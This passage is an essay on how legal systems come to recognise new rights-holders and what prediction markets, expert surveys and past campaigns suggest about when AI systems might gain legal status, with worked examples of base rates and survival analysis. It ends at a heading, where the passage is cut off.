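# How long legal systems take to recognise new kinds of rights-holder, and what that implies for forecasts about AI

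## What does it mean for the law to recognise a new kind of entity?

Legal personhood, also called legal personality, is the status that allows an entity to hold rights or owe duties in its own name. Human beings, companies and states have it today, but slave-holding societies treated some human beings as property for most legal purposes, and English common law merged much of a married woman's legal identity with her husband's. Over the past few centuries, legislatures and courts have extended rights or personhood to enslaved people, women, new forms of company, some rivers and a few animals. The time from first proposal to binding law ranged from two years to more than a century.

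AI systems are not on the list. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that wherever the law has settled the matter, it treats AI as an object, like a car, and not as a subject that can hold rights. Some people predict when this will change, and others predict that it never will. Earlier extensions of legal recognition can be used to check these forecasts, provided one is clear about what each entity received and how far a past case can guide predictions about a new one.

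### Persons, rights, duties and standing

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. A newborn baby is a legal person and can own a house, although an adult has to manage it for her. Lawyers call human beings natural persons and all other legal persons juristic persons. The standard example of a juristic person is a company, which can own a warehouse, sue a supplier and outlive all its founders. The law professor Simon Chesterman notes in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that the vast majority of legal systems work with these two kinds of legal person.

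Rights and duties usually come in pairs. In an example from Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023), an introduction to the field, Maria owes Ali money, so Ali has a right to the payment and Maria has a duty to make it. Theorists disagree about why Ali has the right. On the will theory, he has it because he can choose to demand the money or to let Maria off. On the interest theory, he has it because payment is good for him. Both theories give Ali a right, but they can differ about a dog, which cannot demand or waive anything but plainly benefits from a law against beating it. Two lawyers who agree on what that law says may therefore still disagree about whether the dog has a right.

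Standing is the ability to bring a claim before a court, directly or through a representative. If a careless driver injures a baby, a parent can sue in the baby's name, so the baby has standing. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, a lawyer sued the US government on behalf of all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins over the Navy's wartime use of a loud submarine-hunting sonar. The federal appeals judge William Fletcher (2004) accepted that underwater noise harms marine life. He also saw nothing in the US Constitution to stop Congress from authorising a suit in an animal's name, since companies, ships and infants already sue in theirs. But Congress had not done so. The Endangered Species Act lets any "person" sue to protect endangered animals, but its definition of a person leaves animals out, so the whales lacked standing despite the laws protecting them.

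Courts and legal theorists disagree about how many rights an entity needs to count as a person. On one version of what Kurki calls the Orthodox View, a single right or duty is enough. A New York court in 2014 required both, and refused rights to a chimpanzee partly because chimpanzees cannot bear duties. That test would also exclude babies. Kurki prefers to think of personhood as a bundle: protection of life and liberty, owning property, not being someone's property, legal standing, making contracts, and answering for crimes. An entity can hold part of the bundle without the rest. US law treated enslaved people as non-persons for most purposes but as persons when the state wanted to prosecute them. Forrest, a former federal judge, similarly argues in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024) that US law has never had a single definition of "person" and that people inside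 the category have held very different rights. The question "Will AI become a legal person?" is therefore too coarse to forecast.

### Five levels of status

A scale with five levels does better.

1. Symbolic statement. Someone in authority announces a status, and nobody's enforceable rights or duties change.
2. Protection by duties placed on humans. The law forbids people to do certain things to the entity, which has no claim of its own. Animal-cruelty statutes work this way.
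3. A right enforced through a guardian or representative. The entity holds a right in its own name, and a human can go to court on its behalf. Ecuador's constitution, for instance, gives nature a right to respect for its existence.
4. Juristic person. The entity can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, as a company can.
5. Status close to a human being's. The entity has fundamental protections, nobody can own it, and the state cannot dissolve it at its discretion.

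Recognition means a binding law or final court ruling that gives an entity a legal status it lacked. Level 1 does not meet that definition. Level 2 is a harder case, because the law is binding but barely changes the entity's own legal position. Fletcher, for example, wrote that animals have "many legal rights" in the same opinion that kept them out of court. It seems safer to count recognition from level 3, where the entity itself holds a claim. Otherwise a law against smashing household robots would count as recognition of AI, even though Chesterman suggests that such a law might exist mainly to spare human feelings.

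Some entities do not fit neatly into one level. New Zealand's Whanganui River is a legal person by statute, with capacities that include owning property, but human guardians must exercise them on its behalf. Infants have level 5 status but cannot sign a contract. The scale ranks kinds of legal position and is a poor guide to what an entity can do unaided.

The gap between levels 4 and 5 is wider than the numbering suggests. Alexander and colleagues describe companies as "constituted" by law and human beings as "recognized" by it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that a state can therefore dissolve a company it has created, but cannot unmake a natural person, even if it wrongly refuses to register one. Adding rights to a company thus does not turn it into something like a human being. American companies have some constitutional rights and can still be dissolved.

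It can also be unclear who holds the status. Alexander and colleagues argue that when a river becomes a legal person, the person is strictly an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, because a legislature could abolish the legal person but not the river. Kurki holds that a statute can either attribute personhood to a mountain directly or set up a "Mountain X Management Entity" to look after it, and that the practical effects may be much the same. For AI, the distinction could decide whether a forecast comes true. Delaware's 2026 draft bill for an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) is a proposal at level 4, but the legal person it would create is the company, not the AI agents that would manage it.

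### The robot citizen

In October 2017 Sophia, a humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, appeared on stage at an investment conference in Riyadh. According to DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017), the moderator announced that Sophia had become the first robot to receive Saudi citizenship, and the robot replied that it was honoured. The Culture and Information Ministry confirmed the news but did not answer when DW asked what benefits the citizenship carried.

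Sophia belongs at level 1, although headlines called its citizenship a first and in a sense it was. Nobody has pointed to a right that Sophia could enforce, a duty it owed, or a court that would hear its claim. Kurki calls the legal implications, if there are any, "extremely unclear" and treats the episode as a marketing stunt. Chesterman agrees, and adds the example of Tokyo's grant of online "residency" that year to a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. Saudis could see the difference from real citizenship, which DW noted brings a share of the kingdom's oil revenues. In The World's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017), a Saudi mother whose own daughter lacked citizenship said the robot's citizenship hit "a sore spot".

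Courts can make symbolic statements too, and those are easier to mistake for law. In 1988 the appeals court that later heard the whale case wrote that the palila, an endangered Hawaiian bird, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". At least two lower courts relied on that sentence to hold that animals could sue. In 2004 Fletcher judged it little more than "rhetorical flourishes", because the Sierra Club and other human plaintiffs had standing and nobody had asked the court to decide whether the bird did. Anyone who had dated animal standing in the United States from 1988 would then have had to withdraw that date.

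Even the wording of a statute can mislead about whether an entity has rights. Virginia law gives a delivery robot on a pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", and the philosopher David Gunkel reads this as a genuine grant of rights to robots. Kurki doubts it. Virginia's statute gives rights to bicycles as well, and the natural reading is that the drafters wanted to apply the pedestrian rules to these machines without writing them all out again. If a driver crushes a delivery robot, the compensation presumably goes to its owner. A good test of any claimed breakthrough seems to be who can sue when someone harms the entity, and who gets the money.

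### Two routes to recognition

Entities have reached the upper levels for two quite different reasons. On the instrumental route, lawmakers grant a status because it is useful to people. Companies are the clearest case: the form lets a group hold property together, limits what each investor can lose, and carries on when members leave or die. On the moral route, people seek recognition because they think the entity deserves it for its own sake, as opponents of slavery did. (Chesterman calls these the instrumental and inherent rationales. French lawyers, confusingly, call a company a *personne morale*, where the adjective refers to convention and has nothing to do with ethics.)

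A single case can mix the two. On Kurki's reading, the legal scholar Christopher Stone, whose 1972 article proposed rights for natural objects, argued for them mostly as a practical way to protect the environment. Many people who support rights for rivers believe that nature matters in itself, and they can vote for the same bill as people whose reasons are practical.

The instrumental argument for AI personhood usually starts from accountability. If an autonomous system causes harm that no human intended or could have foreseen, making the system a legal person would give the victim someone to sue. Chesterman replies that this could make things worse. A car maker could tell the victim to claim against the car, which owns nothing. Requiring the system to hold assets or insurance would partly answer that objection, but compulsory insurance might be enough without making the system a legal person.

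The moral argument depends on whether AI systems have, or will have, experiences or interests of their own. Chesterman thinks that no current system shows evidence of this, and that fluent speech is not evidence. He also thinks that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, but that none has to and none should for now. Forrest disagrees with him more about how to act under uncertainty than about the AI systems themselves. Forrest thinks that if we cannot tell whether an AI is sentient, "the ethical tie" should go to the AI.

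The route matters to a forecaster because it affects the level an entity is likely to reach and the obstacles it faces. Supporters of an instrumental proposal usually seek level 4 and have to persuade a legislature that the new form will be useful. Moral campaigners may seek level 3 or level 5, and have to change people's minds about what the entity is. Historically, the two routes have taken very different amounts of time.

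### Why forecasters start from past cases

A base rate is how often, or how fast, an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. The reference class is the set of cases chosen as comparable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of ten similar campaigns won recognition within twenty years. A forecaster would start by giving an eleventh campaign about a 30 per cent chance of winning recognition in the same time, then adjust for whatever is unusual about it.

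Psychologists call this taking the outside view. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a 2019 tournament question on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile that summer. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. The date of the last launch gives at least a rough starting point for a probability, whereas the remark about Kim, though it may well be true, is hard to turn into one.

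Karvetski and colleagues then scored tens of thousands of written forecasts for signs of such comparisons. Among 485 online workers, the correlation between using comparison classes and accuracy was modest, at 0.18. Across four years of an earlier tournament it was 0.32, the highest for any feature of the writing that they tested. These correlations do not establish that using comparison classes improves accuracy. Better forecasters also wrote more, although using comparison classes correlated with accuracy more strongly than length did. The researchers acknowledge that insight into an unusual decision-maker will sometimes beat a crude comparison. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, includes the instruction to settle the base rate before considering specifics, so that a vivid but unrepresentative story does not dominate.

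Because AI has so many vivid details, there is reason to look first at earlier candidates for legal status and only then at what is new about AI. Each earlier candidate also looked like a special case to the people arguing about it, and a forecaster who starts with what is new about AI has no obvious point at which to stop adjusting the forecast.

The weak point of the method is the choice of reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that a single event fits into many reference classes, which give different probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes him and argues that this is not really a problem, because we construct probabilities with models and there need be no single true one to find. Even if that settles the philosophical question, anyone forecasting AI's legal status must still decide whether to compare AI to a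 new type of company, a river, a chimpanzee or a disenfranchised human being, and the resulting forecasts differ by decades.

### "AI will have legal standing by 2035"

If that sentence is used as a forecast, it needs to specify what would make it true. If an announcement is enough, Saudi Arabia made it true in 2017. If it is enough for a company run by AI agents to sue a customer over an unpaid invoice, the forecast looks likely, because companies have been suing people for centuries, the change needed is mostly to the rules on who may manage one, and only one legislature anywhere in the world would have to make it. A sceptic could fairly object, however, that the party in court would be the company and not the AI.

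At level 3, the sentence means that a guardian could go to court to protect an AI system for the system's own sake, which would first require a legislature or court to accept that the system has interests of its own. At level 5, it means that some state would give up the power to delete an AI at its discretion. Alexander and Simon have worked out in detail how such rights could coexist with a mandatory off-switch, but they judge that current systems do not meet the leading criteria for that status, and they do not advocate building ones that would. Level 5 looks very unlikely in the roughly nine years left. Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen before 2035 could still put the sentence at 80 per cent and 2 per cent, because they have different levels in mind.

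## What has been forecast about AI's legal status?

Users of Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates, forecast whether any part of the United States will give AI legal rights or protect it from abuse before 2035. In December 2024 the combined forecast for this question, *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse*, was 22 per cent. It drew on 213 forecasters, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 12 to 35 per cent. By November 2025 the forecast had fallen to 15 per cent, according to a link beside an older Metaculus question, *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed* (2022). If the chance per year were constant, the shorter time remaining would explain only about two of the seven points, so forecasters seem to have grown more doubtful.

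The "or" makes this a level 2 forecast. As worded, a single state law against abusing household robots would fulfil it, even if the robots gained no claim of their own.

*When will U.S. law recognize an artificial entity as a natural person?* (Metaculus, 2023) is a level 5 forecast, the top of the scale. By March 2025, 26 forecasters had answered it. The median answer was October 2050, with a quarter of the probability before November 2041 and 22 per cent after the question's date range ends in January 2070. This seems inconsistent with the 2035 forecast, which gave even a law against abusing robots only a 15 per cent chance by the end of 2034. Lawmakers would have to move extraordinarily fast after that for human-like status to have a 25 per cent chance seven years later. Different people probably answered the two questions, and those who chose to forecast when an artificial entity will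 become a natural person are likely to take the idea more seriously than most.

### Play-money markets

On Manifold, users bet play money on questions that other users write, and the price serves as a probability. A question's resolution rules matter more than its title for interpreting that probability.

The Manifold market *Will at least some AIs receive legal protections against cruelty* resolves yes if Congress, a state legislature, a court or a regulator protects some category of AI from cruel or degrading treatment before 2050. The motive doesn't matter, so a statute meant to keep children from seeing a battered robot would count.

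Two Manifold markets concern AI property rights. *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?* requires federal law to let at least one AI system do two of three things: own assets, hold financial accounts, or carry out transactions in its own name. State laws do not count. *Will some AIs have a right to own property* is looser. Any state or federal statute, ruling or regulation that grants the right before 2050 counts, even if it heavily restricts that right.

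Manifold's *When will a US court first rule that an AI is legally a person?* covers any US court and any kind of legal personhood, including the kind companies have. It resolves on the day of the ruling, even if a higher court later overturns it, so it could resolve without a final ruling that recognises an AI as a person. Six traders on Manifold's *When will US Supreme Court hear a case on AI legal personhood?* gave a 55 per cent chance that the Court will agree to hear such a case before 2040. That forecast doesn't cover how the Court would rule.

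In May 2026, the related markets shown beside Manifold's question *Will an animal in the US be recognized as a person* included several on AI. The table lists the main forecasts.

| Event | Deadline | Level | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gains legal rights or protection from abuse anywhere in the US | Before 2035 | 2 | 15% | Metaculus, Nov 2025 |
| Same event | Before 2035 | 2 | 36% | Manifold, May 2026 |
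| US law protects some AIs from cruelty | Before 2050 | 2 | 73% | Manifold, 21 traders, May 2025 |
| A government legally recognises an AI as a "person" deserving some rights | Before 2029 | Unclear | 35% | Manifold, May 2026 |
| A country grants an AI legal personhood | End of 2030 | 4 or 5 | 22% | Manifold, May 2026 |
| A country recognises AI or robots as non-human persons with legal rights | End of 2055 | 3 or higher | 58% | Manifold, May 2026 |
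| US federal law gives an AI property rights | Before 2040 | 4 | 38% | Manifold, 5 traders, Dec 2025 |
| Any US law lets some AIs own property | Before 2050 | 4 | 29% | Manifold, 23 traders, Dec 2024 |
| A US court rules that an AI is a legal person | None | 4 or 5 | Expected 2053 | Manifold, 15 traders, Apr 2025 |
| US law recognises an artificial entity as a natural person | None | 5 | Median 2050 | Metaculus, 26 forecasters, Mar 2025 |

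These prices cannot all be right. Users of the two sites differ by a factor of more than two on an identically worded question. Manifold users think a government is more likely to recognise an AI as a "person" by the end of 2028 than a country is to grant one legal personhood by the end of 2030, which makes sense only if something like Sophia's citizenship would satisfy the earlier market. The property markets are harder to reconcile. Traders gave the 2050 market a lower chance than the 2040 one, even though it allows ten more years, covers fifty more legislatures, and would be settled by nearly any federal measure that settled the 2040 market. (By September 2025 the price on Manifold had risen slightly to 30 per cent.) With five traders, a single confident user can set a price, and nobody has much reason to tie up play money until 2040 to correct it. These markets safely show little more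 than that bettors think a cruelty law is much more likely than property rights.

A commenter on the 2050 market on AI property ownership asked whether it would count if an AI directed a lawfully chartered company that owned property. The market's written rule excludes companies that use AI, so read literally, it would not. Delaware's AIC bill has since made the question practical. If the bill is enacted, headlines may well announce that AIs can own property while the market stays open.

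### Expert surveys

The most detailed expert forecasts come from Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people, mostly researchers in AI, consciousness and related fields, but also seven professional forecasters. They defined a "digital mind" as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that such a mind would exist by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040 and 50 per cent by 2050.

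For the social questions, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives no later than 2040. The median respondent expected that, ten years after its arrival, 50 per cent of the public would support protecting digital minds from harm and 30 per cent would support civil rights for them. Respondents gave a median 37.5 per cent chance that digital minds' rights would become a top-five political issue in the United States.

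These numbers describe what the public will think and argue about, not what the law will be, and they assume that the most contentious premise is already true. The same respondents gave that premise only about a 40 per cent chance, which reduces the 37.5 per cent figure to roughly 15 per cent, though multiplying group medians is imprecise. Legal recognition would still require a statute or a court victory, and the survey gives no estimate for that step.

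Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The bias may be modest, at least on timing. They cite a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues in which AI researchers and the US public both gave a 50% chance that an AI with subjective experience will exist by 2050.

Law professors have answered a different question, about what the law already allows. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* (2021) cites a survey of professors at leading US law schools, of whom just over 6 per cent thought that some artificially intelligent beings count as legal persons. In another survey, of 500 law professors in English-speaking countries, slightly more than a third saw a reasonable legal basis for granting standing to sentient AI. The second figure is higher partly because the question stipulated sentience and concerned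 only standing. It therefore does not show that a third of law professors support AI personhood.

### Predictions with names and dates

In December 2006, Network Computing's *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans* (2006) reported that robots would have human rights, vote and pay taxes in about 50 years. Its source was a paper of some 700 words that two firms, Outsights and Ipsos MORI, had written for the British government's horizon-scanning centre. The paper's wording was much weaker: if artificial intelligence arrived and spread widely, "calls may be made for human rights to be extended to robots". Beard (2006), a radio reporter in London, noted that the authors took care to deny that they were predicting anything.

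However, Slice of SciFi (2006), reposting a *USA Today* story, reported that the paper put the issue at least another 20 years away, a period that ends in December 2026. The forecast has arguably held if "the issue" meant a robot suing for its own rights, which the paper also discussed, but if it meant people calling for robot rights, the paper was wrong when it appeared, since its only link went to an American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots.

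The coverage irritated the roboticist Alan Winfield enough that he made a proper prediction. In *The Rights of Robot*, Winfield (2007) pointed out that the paper had given its own scenario one star out of three for likelihood and a timescale of 21 to 50 or more years. He predicted that robots would not have human rights within 20 to 50 years. He thought the likelihood "so small as to be negligible", because the step from insect-level to human-level intelligence was so hard.

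Nearly 20 years on, no robot has human rights, so Winfield's conclusion has held so far, but a sceptic today needs a different argument for it. Winfield imagined that robots might one day deserve rights if they were sentient and could discuss art, philosophy and mathematics with us. AI systems can now discuss these subjects, whether or not they are sentient, and the law has hardly changed.

Optimists have tended to choose later dates. According to Fortune (2016), David Levy, who wrote a book on love between humans and robots, told a London conference in December 2016 that human–robot marriage would be legal by 2050. Adrian Cheok, another speaker, defended the date by pointing out that same-sex marriage had seemed outrageous 35 years earlier. Cheok was in effect using a base rate, but he drew it from campaigns that had already succeeded. Those campaigns also changed which humans could marry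 each other, whereas a robot would first have to become the kind of entity that can consent to marriage.

In 2018 David Hanson, whose company built Sophia, went further and predicted that advanced robots will be able to marry, own land and vote in general elections by 2045, according to The Independent's *Robots will have civil rights by 2045*. The prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong. But Hanson sells humanoid robots, and the paper containing the prediction came out alongside a video game about androids fighting for their rights, so it seems fair to give his forecast somewhat less weight.

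Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, argues against AI personhood but thinks that legal rights for AI, at least in some jurisdictions, are "a matter of time". Ehrett also says that personhood is "not a foregone conclusion", and cites an Ohio bill that would forbid it. The prediction doesn't include a date or specify a legal status, so it is compatible with almost any outcome.

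### When "Yes" means very little

Metaculus resolved the question *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?* as Yes, after 26 forecasters had given it a 25 per cent chance. The Parliament's 2017 resolution was a non-binding request that suggested the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so the answer would have been No if the question had required binding law. Ehrett notes that the idea has not resurfaced in later resolutions.

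The mistake also distorts the scores. The community received −142 on Metaculus's baseline scale, where a constant forecast of 50 per cent earns zero. A forecaster who said 5 per cent, correctly reasoning that such a resolution cannot create a legal person, would have scored even lower. The result is therefore misleading as evidence of whether forecasters underestimate legal change for AI, and a base rate built from resolved questions would include a breakthrough that never happened.

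A clearly written rule can also mislead people who read only the headline. In early 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became briefly famous, and the real-money betting site Polymarket opened a market on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by 28 February. Wallstreetcn's *How far is it from AI agents suing humans?* (2026) reported on 1 February that the price had once reached 100 per cent. MEXC's *Polymarket Gives 70% Odds That an AI Agent Will Sue a Human* presented the odds as a sign that the first legal fight between an autonomous agent and a human might be weeks away.

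Under the full rule, as reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks such trades, a court filing that named a Moltbook agent as plaintiff was sufficient. The court did not have to recognise the agent as a person, a human could file on its behalf, and the case would count even if a judge dismissed it for lack of standing. The whales in *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, who lost for lack of standing, would have met the same test. In the last trades that Struct lists, buyers were paying 99.9 cents for a Yes share worth at most a dollar. In all, 1,372 traders had done $663,000 of trading on an event that required no change in anyone's legal status. The agents' independence was also doubtful. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) argued that they acted like emergent minds because their human makers wanted them to.

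Other questions are never resolved. In 2019, Metaculus asked whether laws would be in place before 2025 requiring human-sounding AI to disclose that it is AI (*Before 2025, will laws be in place requiring that AI systems*). Over more than five years, 213 forecasters took part, and Metaculus then annulled the question.

### How well do forecasters read the public?

Forecasters have also tried to predict public opinion about AI rights. The outcome of these forecasts is a number, so there is less room to argue about whether they were right. The Sentience Institute, a research group, runs a US survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). It surveyed 1,232 adults in late 2021 and, before publishing the answers, invited Metaculus users to predict five of the results.

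On Metaculus' *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed*, the median forecast from 30 forecasters was that 15 per cent would support legal rights for sentient robots or AIs. The result was 37 per cent, well above the forecasts' upper quartile of 25 per cent. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) reports similar misses on other questions. Forecasters expected 24 per cent to back a global ban on developing sentient AI, and 58 per cent did. They expected about 4 per cent to call AI welfare one of the world's most important social issues, and 30 per cent did. Their forecasts were much closer for the shares who thought AI might harm future generations and who thought it could ever be sentient.

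Specialists did only somewhat better. The institute's own researchers set ranges for 77 items, each meant to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the true figure. Only 53 of the ranges (69 per cent) did, and three quarters of the misses were underestimates.

Some of the gap may come from the survey. The 37 per cent figure excludes people with no opinion, and including them lowers support to about 32 per cent. It is also hard to believe that nearly a third of Americans in 2021 considered robot welfare one of the world's most important issues. People tend to agree with statements in questionnaires, especially on subjects they have never had to think about. A legislator who relied on the 37 per cent might lose much of that support once the bill had a known cost.

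Support for legal rights barely changed afterwards and was 38 per cent in 2023. The newest published wave covered 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17 per cent thought sentient AI already existed, about the same as in 2021, and that support for banning its development had reached 66 per cent. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025 but gives no results.

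The 2024 study also suggests why forecasters guessed low. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 users of Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. These users had much more experience with AI than the national sample, and showed less moral concern for it and less fear of it. Metaculus users presumably resemble the Prolific users, and may have assumed that the public shared their views.

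Forecasters underestimated support for a ban on sentient AI by even more than they underestimated support for its rights, so it would be a mistake simply to raise every forecast of AI rights. The two views are compatible, because a person can think that a sentient machine would deserve legal rights and, partly for that reason, want nobody to build one. If legislatures enacted a ban, which is the more popular of the two, there might be no sentient AI to give rights to.

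## How is the time from first advocacy to recognition measured?

David Hanson's 2018 prediction that robots will vote by 2045 allowed 27 years for the law to change. To judge whether that is generous, we need to know the lag for past campaigns, which is the number of years from when people began to argue for a legal status (the start date) to when binding law first granted it (the end date). The choice of dates can change the lag by decades, and campaigns that have not yet succeeded have no end date.

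### Choosing the two dates

Same-sex marriage in the United States shows how much the measured time depends on the starting date. It gave new rights to people who were already legal persons, so it is a poor precedent for AI, but its milestones are recent and well documented. In *Marriage Equality's Lessons for Social Movements and Constitutional Change*, Eskridge (2021) counts from the movement's first state victory, in 2003, and finds that all fifty states were issuing licences within a dozen years. But two men in Minnesota had already applied for a marriage licence in 1970 and gone to court when the clerk refused, and counting from then adds 33 years.

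| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court's first major ruling, 2013 | All US states, 2015 | 2 years |
| First US state victory, 2003 | All US states, 2015 | 12 years |
| Minnesota lawsuit, 1970 | First country (the Netherlands), 2001 | 31 years |
| Minnesota lawsuit, 1970 | First US state victory, 2003 | 33 years |
| Minnesota lawsuit, 1970 | All US states, 2015 | 45 years |
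| Minnesota lawsuit, 1970 | Most countries | 56+ years |

The last lag is still growing, because only about forty countries allow same-sex marriage.

Two rules for setting the start date are defensible. One uses the first published argument, such as Stone's 1972 article in the case of rivers. Historians who keep looking can usually find an earlier text, which lengthens the measured lag. The rule also leaves out people who could not get into print, such as the enslaved people who objected to slavery long before anyone published a tract against it. The other rule uses the first organised campaign, bill or lawsuit. These leave dated records, but campaigners sometimes hold back until they think they might win, which makes the lag look short. Where the two rules give different years, it seems best to report both, and anyone comparing AI with past cases has to apply the same rule to each.

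The end date should match the forecast. For "Some country will recognise AI by 2035", it should be the first binding recognition anywhere, which tends to come early because any of nearly 200 countries could go first. For a forecast about the United States, it should be the date of recognition there. For a claim that AI rights will be normal, it should be the year by which most countries had granted recognition.

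Some changes have no clear end date. Married women in Britain and the United States gained control of their property and earnings piece by piece, and Skwire and Lemke (2023) find "no clearly defined date" at which they reached full economic equality. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, recommends an end-point that nobody can misclassify, such as death from any cause rather than from a specific one. The legal equivalent is the day a named statute took effect or a court gave final judgment.

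Inconsistent start dates can exaggerate a trend. Alex Tribou and Keith Collins of Bloomberg compared six American reforms in *This Is How Fast America Changes Its Mind* (2015) and concluded that change now happens faster. They wrote that interracial marriage took almost 200 years to become legal nationwide, and same-sex marriage little more than a decade. According to Visualising Data's *Bloomberg visualisation tracks America's big issues*, their chart counts state laws from 1781, so the 200 years seem to start near the country's founding, whether or not anybody was campaigning then. The count for same-sex marriage starts when the first state let same-sex couples marry, more than thirty years after the Minnesota lawsuit. Tribou and Collins also give a more comparable figure for interracial marriage, 19 years from a California court's ruling against that state's ban to the Supreme Court's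 national ruling. Same-sex marriage took 12 years from the Massachusetts court ruling of 2003. Measured this way, change was still faster the second time, but by a factor of less than two instead of about sixteen.

Medical researchers have had similar trouble measuring how long discoveries take to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on these lags in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* and found few of them comparable, because they measured different things at different points. Three estimates agreed on 17 years, but according to *How long does biomedical research take?*, they covered different, overlapping parts of the process, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked.

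### Campaigns that are still waiting

If a campaign had not succeeded when observation ended, we know only its minimum lag. Statisticians call this a censored case. Similarly, if a patient is still alive when a cancer trial ends, we know only that she survived at least that long.

Dropping unfinished campaigns, or counting them as if they succeeded today, makes the median lag too low. Suppose five invented campaigns have lags of 10, 20, 30+, 40 and 60+ years, where a plus sign marks a campaign still waiting. Dropping the unfinished campaigns leaves 10, 20 and 40, with a median of 20. Counting them as if they succeeded today gives a median of 30. Slow campaigns are the most likely to be unfinished, so dropping them tends to remove the longest lags, and counting them as finished understates their lags.

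The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes each case for as long as it was observed. The unrecognised share starts at 100 per cent. At each recognition, one multiplies that share by the fraction of cases waiting just beforehand that remain unrecognised.

| Year | Cases still waiting | What happens | Multiply by | Share still unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | One recognition | 4/5 | 80% |
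| 20 | 4 | One recognition | 3/4 | 60% |
| 30 | 3 | Observation of one case ends | No change | 60% |
| 40 | 2 | One recognition | 1/2 | 30% |
| 60 | 1 | Observation of one case ends | No change | 30% |

The median is 40 years, because year 40 is the first in which the share of campaigns still waiting falls to half or below. That is twice the median from the finished cases alone. The campaign that has waited 30 years still affects the estimate because it counts among those waiting at years 10 and 20. The data are not enough to calculate an average lag, since nobody knows when, or whether, the last 30 per cent will succeed.

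Real statistics can mislead in the same way. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites research on laboratory discoveries that seemed likely to lead to treatments. The median wait was 24 years among those that led to prominent human studies, but only a quarter of the promising discoveries had reached a clinical trial after 20 years. The 24-year median leaves out discoveries that never led to a prominent human study, so it is not the typical wait for all promising discoveries.

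As Clark and colleagues explain, the Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that cases that drop out of observation are as likely to succeed later as the cases that remain. That is reasonable when observation ends only because the study stops in 2026. It fails when a researcher stops counting time because the campaigners gave up. People tend to abandon hopeless causes, so the remaining campaigns will make success look too fast. It seems safer to keep counting time after a campaign is abandoned. The same applies after a pre-emptive ban, a law that rules out a status before any court or legislature has granted it, because a later legislature can repeal the ban.

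The method also assumes that early and late cases have the same prospects of recognition. Only a campaign that began by 1926 can have a lag of 100 years, and such campaigns often began under a parliament that only men had elected. A campaign that began in 2000 can contribute only a short lag or a censored one. If legal change has sped up, the estimate mixes slower early cases with faster recent ones and is accurate for neither period.

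### A constant chance per year

The hazard rate is the chance per year that recognition arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If that chance stays constant, it can be estimated as the number of recognitions divided by the total years that all the cases have waited. The invented campaigns have three recognitions in 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 60 = 160 years of waiting, which gives a hazard rate of 3/160, or about 1.9 per cent a year. At that rate, half of all campaigns would succeed within about 37 years, and any campaign still waiting would have a 17 per cent chance of recognition in the next decade. Leaving out the unfinished cases would more than double the rate, to 3/70, or 4.3 per cent.

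Unlike Kaplan–Meier, this estimate can extend past the end of the data, but it relies on a strong assumption that a campaign has the same chance of success in its first year as in its fiftieth. Clark and colleagues sketch several alternatives from medicine, where the risk of death may rise over time, as with leukaemia, or fall, as it does for patients recovering from surgery. A campaign's chances might similarly rise as its supporters grow in number and win elections, or fall if legislators who have repeatedly refused find it easier to refuse again.

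Mixing unlike cases can also make the hazard appear to fall. Suppose half the campaigns in a dataset have a 20 per cent chance of succeeding each year and the rest have a 1 per cent chance. The combined rate starts above 10 per cent. After twenty years, nearly all the campaigns with the higher chance have succeeded and left the sample, so the combined rate is down to about 1 per cent, although no campaign's chances have changed. This is a good reason not to pool cases from the instrumental and moral routes.

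A constant rate also doesn't account for crises, which can shorten the delay. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* considered how the average 17-year lag between medical research and its application might shrink to 17 months or less in a pandemic. The first COVID-19 vaccines won approval within a year of the virus's discovery.

### When nothing has happened yet

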